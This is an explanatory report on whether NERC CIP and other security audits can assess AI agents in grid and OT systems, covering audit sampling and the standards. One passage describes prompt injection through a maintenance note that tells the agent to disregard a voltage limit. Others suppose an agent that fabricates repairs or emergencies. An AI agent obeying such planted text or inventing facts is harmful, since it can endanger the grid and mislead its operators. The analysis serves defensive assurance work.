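# Whether Current Security Audits Can Evaluate the Risks of AI Automation in Critical Infrastructure

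## What a security audit checks and where AI enters critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, water, communications and transport. Operators, the companies and public bodies that run these systems, have used computers to monitor and control physical equipment for decades. In the more closely regulated sectors, outside auditors periodically conduct security audits of these computers. A security audit is a structured check of whether an organisation's security meets stated criteria, based on evidence the auditor collects.

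Operators are now adding AI automation to the same systems. AI automation here means machine-learning models, language models and AI agents (software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through other systems) when they advise on, make or carry out decisions that people or fixed logic made before. Whether existing audits can find the risks of this automation depends first on what auditors do. The North American power grid is a good example because its security rules are mandatory and its auditors publish a good deal about their methods.

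### How an audit proceeds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the reliability rules for the high-voltage grid, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The cybersecurity rules are called NERC CIP, for critical infrastructure protection. NERC delegates the auditing to six regional bodies, and FERC staff have also run their own audits every year since fiscal 2016.

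To set the scope of an audit, the regional body first estimates how much harm the operator could do to the grid if things went wrong. ReliabilityFirst's *Compliance Oversight Plan* page explains that the regional body then records the operator's main risk areas, a recommended monitoring interval and the tools its staff will use. NERC and the regional bodies also agree each year on risks that take priority in every region. Texas RE, the regional body for Texas, introduces these in its *2026 CMEP IP*.

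The criteria come from the standards, each of which consists of requirements. To meet them, the operator puts controls in place, which are specific safeguards such as an access limit, a log or an approval step. When a utility dismisses someone, CIP-004, the standard on personnel, gives it 24 hours to remove that person's physical and remote access to its more important sites. NERC publishes worksheets that describe the kinds of evidence an operator might offer for a requirement. According to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), the worksheets do not demand any specific piece of evidence or a single approach.

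Before anyone can check a control, the operator has to list what the control should protect. The operator sorts its control systems into high, medium and low impact, and the category determines which requirements apply. A programmable device is covered if its loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. Devices on the same protected network, and those that guard access to it, are also covered. A program that predicts which transformer will wear out next year could fall outside this definition if it runs on an office server.

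Inventories can be wrong even when no AI is involved. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes operators that left small generators out of the total when they rated their control centres. The threshold for the medium-impact rules is 1,500 megawatts in one interconnection, and audit staff had seen cases where more than 500 small generators had a combined capability above 1,700 megavolt-amperes, a closely related unit. A control centre rated too low may lack controls that the correct rating would require.

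Once the auditors have the inventory, they ask for documents in two rounds. At Level 1, the operator lists its devices, staff, network access points and other items. The auditors then choose items from those lists and request detailed evidence on them at Level 2, as NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) describes. For the rule about dismissed staff, the operator would provide a list of people at Level 1 and the access records of a few of them at Level 2.

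Auditors sample because they can seldom check everything. NERC's *ERO Sampling Handbook* (2015) describes two kinds of sample. Auditors draw statistical samples at random so that they can extend the result to the whole list, while for judgmental samples they pick the items they think are most informative. The handbook's usual setting for statistical samples is 95% confidence, which means that if auditors repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true failure rate. Auditors may take fewer items when a review of the operator's risks or internal controls justifies it, provided they write down why. Because the operator writes the list, they should also check that it is complete before drawing from it. Where a standard sets no period for keeping records, the handbook directs auditors to the most recent two years, though for some bulky records only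 90 days of data may exist. NERC has revised the surrounding audit manual since the handbook came out, reaching version 9 in 2026.

Documents show only what an operator intended or recorded, so auditors also interview managers and technical specialists, watch employees demonstrate their procedures, and inspect equipment in the field to see what staff do. FERC staff list all of these methods in their account of a CIP audit, but no attempt to break in. Operators must do most of the technical testing themselves. CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, requires them to assess their more important systems for vulnerabilities at least every 15 months, and the auditor then examines the record of that assessment.

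An audit ends with findings, which may be potential violations or recommendations that go beyond the rules. For each confirmed problem, the operator names a responsible person, plans and carries out a fix, and shows that it worked. The regulator can also impose a penalty. In the 2025 audits, FERC staff found that most of the operators' security processes met the mandatory requirements, but that potential violations and security risks remained. The anonymized report gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how large those risks were. The findings still illustrate why auditors distinguish meeting the written requirements, or compliance, from being secure.

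NERC's *Compliance Oversight Plan (COP) Report Template* sorts operators into six categories, based on their inherent risk and their record, and sets a target interval for monitoring each. The interval is one to three years for higher-risk operators, three to five for moderate-risk operators and five to seven for lower-risk operators. For those with a good record, it rises to two to four years, four to six, and six or more, respectively. Monitoring can mean a full audit, a narrower spot check or a self-certification, where the operator vouches for itself. NERC requires an audit at least once every three years only for organisations that balance supply and demand, coordinate reliability across a region or operate the transmission network. A company that retrained a model every month would put 36 versions into service in three years.

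### Compliance audits, technical audits and certification

NERC's regional bodies conduct compliance audits. *OT Security Audits* (Niedermaier, 2026), a set of teaching notes written with AI assistance, distinguishes these from technical audits, in which examiners look at the systems themselves, and from operational audits, which cover procedures, training and incident response. The categories overlap in practice but are still useful, because "we passed our audit" can mean very different things.

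A public authority or its delegate usually conducts a compliance audit. The audited power company does not choose its NERC auditor, and NERC recovers its costs through charges on the companies that deliver electricity, which pass them on to consumers. In the European Union, national authorities enforce the NIS2 directive of 2022, which covers energy, water, transport, digital infrastructure and other sectors. An authority may inspect an "essential" organisation itself or order a targeted audit by an independent body. The audited organisation normally pays for the independent audit.

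Technical audits range from a review of firewall settings to a penetration test, in which testers try to break in with the owner's permission. The operator's own security team may do the work, or the operator may hire a specialist firm and agree on what the testers can touch. That agreement tends to restrict testing of industrial equipment, because a network scan that would barely affect an office server can stall an old controller, which may leave a valve closed. Operators therefore often limit the audit to passive review or test a copy of the system.

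Certification ends in a certificate that others can rely on. The best-known example is ISO 27001, a general international standard for how an organisation manages information security. The organisation chooses and pays an accredited certification body. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year, and covers only the sites and activities named in its scope. IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, with separate parts for operators, system installers and component makers. A manufacturer can pay to have a controller certified under IEC 62443, but the certificate covers the product as designed and shipped, and a customer may still install the controller badly. The examined party often pays the examiner, which is a possible source of bias.

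Many operators have no compulsory security auditor. Only a relatively small number of the sixteen critical sectors in the United States have a sector regulator, according to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing on research by Tim Roxey, formerly NERC's chief security officer, with a working group of control-system suppliers. In the other sectors, operators commission audits because a customer, an insurer or their own board wants them.

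### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. People lose data or time when office IT fails, but an OT failure can spill sewage or black out a district, so engineers have long arranged OT in layers with guarded connections between them. They usually describe these layers with the Purdue model, in which the lowest level is the equipment that touches the physical process and the highest levels are the company's business networks.

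In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), used the model to show where AI fits. The table gives one use of AI at each level.

| Purdue level | What is there | One use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Sensor readings serve as training data for predictive models |
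| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one piece of a process | A small pre-trained model in the controller spots abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and software through which staff oversee a process | A model detects early signs of an equipment fault and alerts staff |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that store and analyse data for a whole site | A model predicts when machines will need maintenance |
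| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems for planning, purchasing and analysis | Language models and agents streamline work between engineers and business staff |

The table does not show which uses operators have adopted, because CISA and its partners describe these uses as both established and potential. They place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where language models may work on data exported from the plant.

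Separating a language model from the machinery offers only limited reassurance. Suppose an AI agent on the business network schedules maintenance. It has no connection to any pump, and a firewall review would find no problem. But if the agent keeps postponing one pump's inspection, a crew that trusts the schedule will not inspect it.

### Kinds of AI and degrees of control

A predictive model learns from past data to estimate a specific quantity, such as tomorrow's demand for water or the chance that a bearing will fail this month. A language model takes in text and produces text, and its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An AI agent takes actions, such as querying a database, then opening a work order and sending it. Many agents contain a language model, though some combine other techniques.

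AI systems also differ in how much authority the operator gives them. A model that plans the pumping for a town's reservoir, for example, may display a suggested schedule and leave the rest to the control-room staff. It may prepare the commands and wait for someone to approve them. Or it may send the commands itself, perhaps within limits that fixed logic enforces, while staff watch and can step in. The code could be identical in all three arrangements, but the number of chances to catch a mistake before water moves would differ. The kind of AI doesn't determine its authority either, since a simple predictive model in a controller can have more direct power over equipment than the most capable language model in the head office.

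*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a paper by suppliers, proposes a "bright line" between permissible and impermissible uses of AI, based on whether a system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Under this proposal, generative AI, which includes language models, must not control high-consequence systems autonomously, but it may advise a human "command broker" who makes the final decision. CISA and its partner agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of OT without a person in the loop. Predictive machine learning can be deterministic, so it can fall on the permitted side of the suppliers' line.

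This is a reasonable starting point, but determinism is a weaker assurance than it sounds. A deterministic model can return the same wrong answer every time. It may also become wrong more often through drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when the data or the process departs from what the model was trained on. According to the briefing, a machine-learning algorithm may also continue to learn and adjust in use. If it does, the model in service is no longer quite the one tested last year, even if it is deterministic.

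### Three ways an audit can fail

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably. If an operator adds AI automation and then passes its security audit, how much assurance does the result give about the AI? It gives little if the result would have been the same whether or not the AI was dangerous, which can happen for three reasons.

The audit criteria may omit the risk. For example, the reservoir model may have learned from ten years of data before a large factory opened in the town. The auditor correctly confirms that only authorised staff can reach the server, that someone approved each software change, and that the logs are intact. But no criterion covers whether the forecasts are still accurate, so the auditor has no reason to check. Security standards developed mainly to address intruders and unauthorised changes, and this case involves neither.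 Preventing control systems from causing physical harm when something breaks is traditionally the job of functional safety specialists, who may not be on the audit team.

Even when a standard includes a criterion for a problem, the auditor's method may be unable to detect it. Suppose the standard requires the model to perform reliably, and the auditor draws thirty of last year's pumping decisions at random and finds them all sound. If the model goes wrong only when a drought coincides with a pipe repair, the sample very probably contains no such day, and there may have been none all year. The auditor can therefore follow the method correctly and still learn almost nothing about how the model performs in those conditions.

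The problem may also stay hidden because someone benefits. An operator that cut its night shift because of the model may be reluctant to list it in the inventory. A certification body that wants next year's contract may accept an audit scope that excludes the pumping system. This can happen without anyone lying, because a narrow scope costs everyone less and the auditor can still work honestly within it.

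These failures require different fixes and different evidence. Adding a clause to a standard will fix an omitted criterion, but it will not give auditors better tools or make operators more willing to have problems exposed. Omissions can be found by reading the standards. Identifying the limits of a method requires statistics and experiments, and finding out who benefits from silence requires examining contracts and savings. The audit report alone cannot show which failure is present, because a clean report looks the same in each case.

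## What the standards and official guidance ask about AI

The CIP standards, the mandatory security rules for the North American grid, contain no requirements written for AI. The blogger Tom Alrich points out in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became common, so they neither permit nor forbid it. Their general rules still apply to any computer that can quickly affect the grid, including one that runs an AI agent.

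Suppose a utility buys an AI agent built around a vendor's language model and installs it on a server in a medium-impact control centre. Every few minutes the agent reads substation voltages and maintenance crews' notes, then adjusts the taps on large transformers, which determine how much voltage the transformers deliver. A voltage sensor sticks at a high reading. A technician files a note about the fault, but the agent misreads it and keeps lowering a voltage that is already too low. If this continues under heavy load, lines may disconnect and customers may lose power, even though nobody broke into the system or altered the software without permission.

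An auditor who examined this utility in October 2026 would apply CIP-002-5.1a, CIP-004-7, CIP-005-7, CIP-007-6, CIP-010-4 and CIP-013-2, all of which NERC wrote before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. FERC approved eleven revised standards in March 2026, but they don't take effect until 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The revisions are meant to allow the secure use of "virtualization and other new technologies" (FERC, 2026). Virtualization lets one physical machine run several simulated computers. *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists changes that concern where software runs and who administers it. These changes would still leave the agent's decisions unexamined.

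Two other standards did change in 2026, though their subjects have little to do with a misread maintenance note. A new version of CIP-003, on security management, took effect on April 1, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP April 2026 Update Letter* (2026). A new version of CIP-012, on communication between control centres, followed on July 1, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP July 2026 Update Letter* (2026).

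### Categorising the agent's server

The auditor starts with CIP-002 and asks whether the utility has listed every system that could harm the grid within 15 minutes. Wrong tap settings can lower the voltage in minutes, so the server belongs on the list. The utility passes if it has listed the server and given a sound reason for the rating.

That rating depends on what the server could affect. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up* explains that major control centres rate high, while larger control centres, large substations and large generators rate medium. All other covered assets rate low. An agent that moves transformer taps on its own would get the same rating as one that prepares the command and waits for approval. The auditor has no reason to ask how much authority the utility gave the agent, or even whether the software makes decisions.

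If the same agent adjusted equipment at several small solar farms, the audit would cover far less. The standard on configuration changes, for instance, exempts operators that have no high- or medium-impact systems. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) concludes that most of the OT on the grid now falls into the low-impact category or below it. The share with stronger protection has been shrinking for a decade. Most of the requirements that follow may therefore not apply to many future agents.

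### Personnel, perimeters and system security

Under CIP-004, the auditor asks who has access to the system and whether each person has had a background check and security training. The utility would have these records for the engineers who administer the agent and for any vendor staff with access, but not for the agent itself, which can change more settings in a day than any of them.

Some grid security specialists have discussed rewriting CIP-004 so that an AI agent could hold access much as an employee does, according to Alrich's post on Energy Central. He thinks this is a terrible idea. It would also do little to prevent the error in the example, because background checks screen out people who might abuse their access, whereas the agent used its access as the utility intended and got the voltage wrong. The version of CIP-004 due in 2028 extends the checks to people who administer shared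 virtual machines, but Morgan Lewis mentions no equivalent for software.

CIP-005 covers the electronic perimeter, the boundary around the control centre's network. The auditor asks what crosses the boundary and why. A network diagram, a list of firewall rules with a reason for each, and proof that remote users need more than a password would satisfy most of the requirement. The link that brings maintenance notes to the agent would appear among the approved connections, but the auditor would not need to read the notes.

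But the content of the notes matters, because a language model receives both its instructions and its information as text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding a command in material the model reads. A contractor who is allowed to file notes could write that the agent should disregard the lower voltage limit, and the firewall would let this through like any other note.

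If the vendor ran the model in its own cloud, voltage readings would have to leave the perimeter and commands would have to come back in. NERC is exploring a separate "100-series" of standards for such arrangements, which Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes as a parallel and more flexible framework. NERC's cloud drafting project now has high priority and took informal comments until August 21, 2026, according to *CIP Roadmap*, a presentation by one of its managers (Buchanan, 2026).

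CIP-007 covers the security of each machine, including patches, open ports, malware protection, accounts and logs. The utility would show that it patched the agent's server on time and closed the ports it did not need. The security logs from the afternoon of the fault would show a valid account signing in normally. With only these records, a utility could pass the audit and still be unable to tell whether the agent had read the technician's note, let alone why it misread it. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs, under an identity distinct from ordinary machine and user accounts, so that investigators can trace its decisions, but CIP auditors cannot require this.

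### Changes to the agent

NERC's *CIP-010-4*, the standard on configuration changes, comes closest to examining the agent itself. It requires the utility to record a baseline of five items for each machine or group of machines: the operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source applications, custom software, network ports and security patches. Someone with authority must approve any departure from the baseline, and the utility must update the record within 30 days. NERC's *CIP Evidence Request Tool Release Notes v10* shows that auditors ask for the baseline installed in production on a given date. A spreadsheet of the five items and an authorised request for each change would normally pass.

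Suppose the vendor sends a new version of the language model. The standard does not mention AI models, but it seems natural to treat one as application software, so the new version would trigger the procedure. Before installing it, staff would identify which CIP-005 and CIP-007 security controls it might affect. Afterwards they would verify that those controls still worked, for example that the firewall still blocked unapproved traffic. They would not have to check whether the new model handles a stuck sensor better or worse than the old one. In a high-impact control centre they would also have to test the change in advance, where technically feasible, but that test, too, is meant to protect the security controls.

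Some changes might not trigger the procedure. The utility's written instructions to the agent could count as custom software, though a utility could reasonably disagree. The documents the agent consults and the data it learned from are harder to fit under any of the five items. Tap positions are not on the list, so the agent could move taps hundreds of times a day without a change request. If a new data centre altered how local voltages behave and the agent's decisions got worse, the baseline would stay the same. The utility must check high-impact systems for baseline changes every 35 days, but those checks would not detect the problem.

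The vulnerability assessment due every 15 months can be done on paper. High-impact systems need an active test every 36 months, where feasible, and usually another before a new machine goes into service. The auditor accepts the date of the assessment and the output of the scanning tool as evidence. A scan might find an unpatched program on the agent's server, but it would not test how the agent responds to a false voltage reading.

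NERC wrote CIP-010-4 to prevent and detect unauthorised changes, and anyone trying to swap the model for a corrupted copy would still have to get past several of its controls.

### Suppliers and network monitoring

Before a utility installs software that changes the baseline, CIP-010-4 requires it to verify who supplied the software and that the file is intact, if the supplier provides a way to do so. Texas RE includes this check in its audit focus on supply chains, according to *CIP-010-4 R1*, a presentation by its compliance manager (Ferris, 2025). For an AI model, the utility could satisfy the auditor by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one the vendor published and keeping a record of the match. The match proves that the utility received the model the vendor intended to send, but it doesn't show what the vendor trained the model on or whether anyone tested it with faulty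 sensors.

CIP-013 covers more broadly how the utility manages the security risks of what it buys. The auditor would expect a plan and evidence that the utility followed it, such as a completed vendor questionnaire. The utility could add questions about the model's behaviour, but the auditor could not cite a violation if the utility asked only about break-ins and software flaws. In 2025, FERC ordered NERC to strengthen the supply chain standards within 18 months of the order taking effect. Buchanan reports that NERC also plans guidance on how to check vendors' answers.

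The guidance from CISA and its partners is more relevant to the example. It advises operators to require vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Such a clause would have obliged the vendor to tell the utility that the agent sometimes misread notes about faulty sensors, but only if the vendor knew.

CIP-015, on monitoring traffic inside the network, is not yet in force. *CIP-015-1 Is Approved*, an opinion piece from Energy Central, says FERC approved it in June 2025 and utilities have until October 2028 to comply. NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026) list a revised version for adoption. Auditors will ask how the utility detects and evaluates unusual traffic, and it can answer with a documented process and records of the alerts it investigated. A harmful tap command comes from the usual server, goes to the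 usual transformer and has the usual format, so it would not trigger an alert unless the monitoring tool also takes account of voltages.

The Energy Central article raises a different problem. If the monitoring tool is itself an AI system and classifies an intruder's traffic as normal, the utility may struggle to tell the auditor why. The article recommends a commercial-sounding remedy, having one AI system challenge another's conclusions, but offers no evidence that it works. It also assumes that an auditor would want an explanation of each classification. The standard does not prescribe a technology, so a utility might instead explain how it tested and tuned the tool and what staff do with its alerts.

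### Comparison with IEC 62443 and ISO 27001

IEC 62443 would lead an auditor to somewhat different questions. In the part that covers whole control systems, all but the lowest security level require the system to identify software processes as well as human users. The agent would therefore need its own identity, which is an improvement on the NERC CIP rules for personnel. The same part requires the system to validate inputs that directly affect its actions. An auditor could use this requirement to ask about the stuck sensor, although a wrong but plausible reading would pass most validation checks. The security levels rank protection by an attacker's skill and resources, so a utility could pay for a higher level and be no safer from an agent that misreads a note.

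ISO 27001 leaves more to the organisation, which assesses its own information security risks, chooses controls and justifies the choice in writing. The certification auditor checks whether it has done what it said. If the utility had listed "the agent misreads a maintenance note" in its risk assessment, the auditor could ask what it had done about it. But the standard concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so the utility could classify a bad voltage decision as an engineering problem, leave it out of the assessment and still keep its certificate.

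### The joint guidance of December 2025

Official guidance covers much more of the agent's behaviour than the standards do. The joint guidance from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners includes a table of ten kinds of risk, seven of which apply directly to the example.

| Risk | Effects that the agencies list | How it could arise in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on the AI | Loss of availability, spread of the attack through the network | Someone hides an instruction in a maintenance note |
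| Poor data quality | Lower safety and availability | A voltage sensor sticks |
| Model drift | Lost productivity, lower safety and availability | A new data centre changes how local voltages behave |
| Lack of explainability | Slower recovery, harder troubleshooting | Engineers cannot establish why the agent misread the note |
| Alarm errors | Unnecessary downtime, unsafe operation | The agent raises false alarms and distracts staff from a real one |
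| Dependence on AI | Reliance on the technology, harder troubleshooting | Staff lose practice at setting taps by hand |
| Unreliable output | Unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage | The agent invents a repair that never took place |

The CIP standards mainly address the first row, but they do not cover the content of the note. The other three risks in the agencies' table are regulatory compliance, added complexity, and incompatibility with older equipment.

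CISA and its partners advise operators to build AI into their existing processes for evaluating and monitoring risk, and to conduct regular security audits of AI systems or obtain proof that the vendor does. They do not propose a separate AI audit. Using existing processes is practical because the utility already has an inventory, a change procedure and people who understand its network. A second audit team could easily duplicate their work or miss how the agent connects to everything else. An AI system is also software, so a missing patch on its server is as dangerous as on any other server.

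The same agencies acknowledge that AI decisions can be difficult to trace or explain, which can complicate regulatory audits. They call it an open question whether current techniques for explaining AI models are good enough for OT. They note that international technical standards for AI are mostly aligned with office IT. The AI standards they recommend come from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, and they tell operators to judge how well these apply to OT.

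The nine agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may be unreliable and can fabricate information. They don't define a safety decision, so the utility might argue that its agent makes routine adjustments and that separate protective equipment handles safety. That would usually be accurate, but if the voltage were already low, lowering it another step would affect safety even if the utility called the change routine.

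Several of the agencies' recommendations would help in the example. They suggest that staff learn to check an AI system's output against other sensors, and that operators set thresholds at which control reverts to conventional automation. If the agent's server compared the stuck sensor's readings with those of a nearby sensor, it would probably detect the mismatch. A threshold could then return control to the older automatic system before the voltage fell too far. The agencies also advise operators to learn the conditions in which an AI system fails, and to compare how often it raises false alarms with how often real faults occur.

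An auditor would find it hard to turn this guidance into pass or fail criteria. It includes a worked business case for a generator, but it does not specify how often an agent may make a mistake or how many faulty sensors the utility should test the agent with. The guidance is also voluntary, as its disclaimer states, so the utility could ignore all of it and still pass its NERC audit.

### Plans at NERC and NIST

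An earlier NERC white paper, from November 2024, covers AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. White papers can inform later rules, but they don't create requirements that an auditor can enforce.

The organisation's later work suggests it has had other priorities. In 2025 its staff set out to evaluate the CIP standards against emerging threats, explicitly including AI, and surveyed the industry about a long list of risks. In the ranking that Buchanan presented in July 2026, the "targeting" of AI tools came 18th of 21, behind supply chains, ransomware, ageing systems and drones. The exact position of an item near the bottom is not very informative, because the survey drew only 88 responses and 43 of them indicated fatigue with the number of risks. The item's wording matters more, because "targeting" refers to attacks on AI, and respondents who worried that an agent might make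 a bad decision had no obvious place on the list to say so.

The resulting recommendations do not include a standard on AI. NERC wants stronger sign-in rules for remote access to low-impact systems, better protection for data that crosses public telecommunications networks, and faster work on cloud services. It has a reasonable case for these priorities. It argues that basic measures, such as an accurate inventory and prompt patching, reduce nearly every major cyber risk, and it warns against adding compliance requirements indiscriminately. A utility also needs to know what is on its network to know where its AI agents are. But even with all these measures in place, the agent would still make the same mistake when the sensor sticks.

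The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose frameworks are generally voluntary, has two relevant projects. It published a preliminary draft of one of them, the Cyber AI Profile, in December 2025. The draft extends NIST's general cybersecurity framework to cover protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and countering attacks that use AI. Because it starts from cybersecurity, it is most useful for the planted instruction and less useful for the stuck sensor.

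The second project, a NIST profile on AI in critical infrastructure, could address the agent's behaviour more directly. NIST published the concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), in April 2026. It gives examples of trustworthy systems, including plant monitoring that watches for "changes in the environment outside verified regions of validity". This means establishing the conditions in which the AI works, then continuing to check that those conditions hold. For the voltage agent, that would mean testing it with missing, stuck and contradictory sensor readings, and restricting it to the conditions in which it had passed. The note also mentions fail-safe operation, and systems that lose function gradually and alert their supervisors.

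The concept note is a plan for the profile and includes a request for public input on use cases, gaps and "sources of confusion". If the profile turns out as Sheh and Stanley describe, it would help a utility specify what it needs from a vendor. An auditor could enforce those requirements only if a regulator or a contract made them binding. The EU AI Act, by contrast, will impose legal duties on some AI used in critical infrastructure.

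### Alrich's argument against AI control

Alrich does not think that better criteria would solve the problem. In his Energy Central post, he proposes two conditions for accepting the risk of any technology. Users must be able to assess the risk reliably before deploying the technology, and they must be confident that the supplier will fix serious problems or warn about them. Email meets both conditions despite the danger of fraudulent messages, because organisations can examine their defences and suppliers can repair flaws in their software. He argues that generative AI meets neither condition.

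Alrich's argument about the first condition is based on how language models work. An older kind of AI, the expert system, consists of if-then rules that engineers write after interviewing specialists, and an auditor can read those rules. A language model learns a vast number of relationships between words during training, which no person can read like a list of rules. Alrich concludes that the model is a black box and that nobody can definitively audit it. He believes that the grid needs "100% certainty", but nobody could be completely certain, for example, that an agent able to disconnect a line in an emergency would never invent an emergency.

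On the second condition, he argues that suppliers who cannot trace an error to its cause cannot be sure they have fixed it. They can block that behaviour, but the problem may come back in a slightly different form. In the example, the vendor might train the agent to handle the technician's exact note correctly, but the agent could still fail when another technician described the same fault in different words. He therefore wants to keep AI agents out of any system that operates or monitors the grid.

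The demand for complete certainty is too strong. Grid companies do not get it from relays, conventional software or their own staff, and they keep spare capacity and backup equipment because all of these fail. Applied consistently, the demand would rule out most of what control rooms already rely on. It is harder to dismiss a more modest demand for good evidence, before the agent controls transformers, that serious errors are rare enough given the damage they could do. Reading the model cannot provide that evidence, and neither can the CIP audit, which covers little of the agent's decision-making.

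Even if nobody can read the model, an auditor could still audit the system around it. For example, the utility could install a simple program that rejects any tap change that would take the voltage below a fixed limit. An auditor could read that program, test it with conventional methods, and confirm that this one check works without understanding the agent. This is close to the joint guidance's recommendation that operators set safe operating bounds.

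But if the limiter took its voltage from the same stuck sensor, it would let every harmful command through. It would need an independent measurement, and the auditor would need to check that it had one. Such a limit also protects only against dangers an engineer has thought to specify. Tap changes at a dozen substations might each stay within their limits and together endanger the grid. So Alrich is right that auditing the agent's surroundings falls short of auditing the agent, although it can be enough for some uses.

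The joint guidance's approach of putting the agent through the existing audit is useful only if somebody adds new questions to that audit. If the utility just puts the server on the inventory and runs the usual checks, it will produce a complete set of records showing that the agent is patched and authorised, and managers may take these as evidence that it is safe to leave in charge. The two positions differ less on what the utility should do today. CISA and its partners would keep language models away from safety decisions and limit AI's active control when no person is in the loop, while Alrich would forbid AI control altogether.

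He makes an exception for language models that only make suggestions to someone with authorised access. He writes that such a model has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes and that none of the CIP requirements apply to it. He sees little danger in such advice unless the person follows it blindly, and he thinks anyone who would do so is remarkably naive.

Suppose the utility has a member of the control-room staff approve each tap change. The agent recommends a lower voltage. The screen shows the same false reading from the stuck sensor, so the recommendation looks sensible and the person approves it within a minute. The person doesn't have to be especially naive to make this mistake, and the agencies treat over-reliance on AI as an ordinary risk, since staff can miss safety information when the AI misses it.

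Alrich's reading of the rules is also open to question. The definition of a covered device, which Industrial Defender's *NERC CIP Checklist* quotes, makes no exception for harm that occurs through a person's actions. If staff routinely act on the agent's advice within a minute or two, an auditor could argue that its server belongs on the list of covered devices. If Alrich is right, a utility that puts a person between the agent and the transformer can also remove the agent from the audit.

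## What sampling and testing can prove about a learned system

Nobody can read a learned model the way an engineer reads if-then rules, so most evidence of its reliability has to come from its behaviour. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. As *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) points out, this does not guarantee that the model will perform as expected in a specific application, so any useful measure of its quality is statistical. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, adds that one wrong answer does not prove a learned system defective, because some wrong answers are always expected. An auditor therefore needs many observations to estimate how often the system fails.

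### Sampling an agent's decisions

Suppose that 1% of the voltage agent's decisions are faulty. An auditor draws 25 decisions at random from a year's log and can recognise a faulty one on sight. The chance that all 25 are sound is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%, so the auditor has about a 22% chance of catching at least one faulty decision. Yet an agent that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so about 1,050 would be faulty.

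If 1% of a system's decisions are faulty, an auditor would need to review 299 decisions for a 95% chance of catching at least one faulty one, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. At a fault rate of 0.1%, the number rises to 2,995. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every faulty decision. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of catching one in a sample of 25 at the 1% fault rate drops from 22% to 12%.

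A sample of 25 works better for what auditors usually check. If a large utility had failed to remove access for 10% of its dismissed staff, a random sample of 25 dismissal records would include at least one such case 93% of the time. An AI system fit for a control room should fail much less often than that, and small samples tend to miss rare failures. A judgmental sample from days with storms or sensor faults would make finding a failure more likely, but auditors could not use it to estimate the failure rate for the whole year.

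### The rule of three

A system that passes every test can still fail. If it fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If n independent tests all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 clean tests give a bound of 1%. The auditor's 25 clean decisions give 12%, or 11.3% without the approximation, so the agent could be getting one decision in ten wrong. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

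### Functional-safety targets

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target range for dangerous failures. For safety functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the target is a probability of failure per demand. For functions that work continuously, it is a rate per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculated how much failure-free operation would support a claim to meet these targets. The table gives their figures, at 95% confidence, for the least demanding end of each range.

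| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

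For a target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, the rule of three gives n = 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so one system would have to run for about 3,400 years without a dangerous failure. A vendor with 1,000 identical installations could accumulate the same number of hours in 3.4 years, as long as it did not change the system and every site had the same operating conditions.

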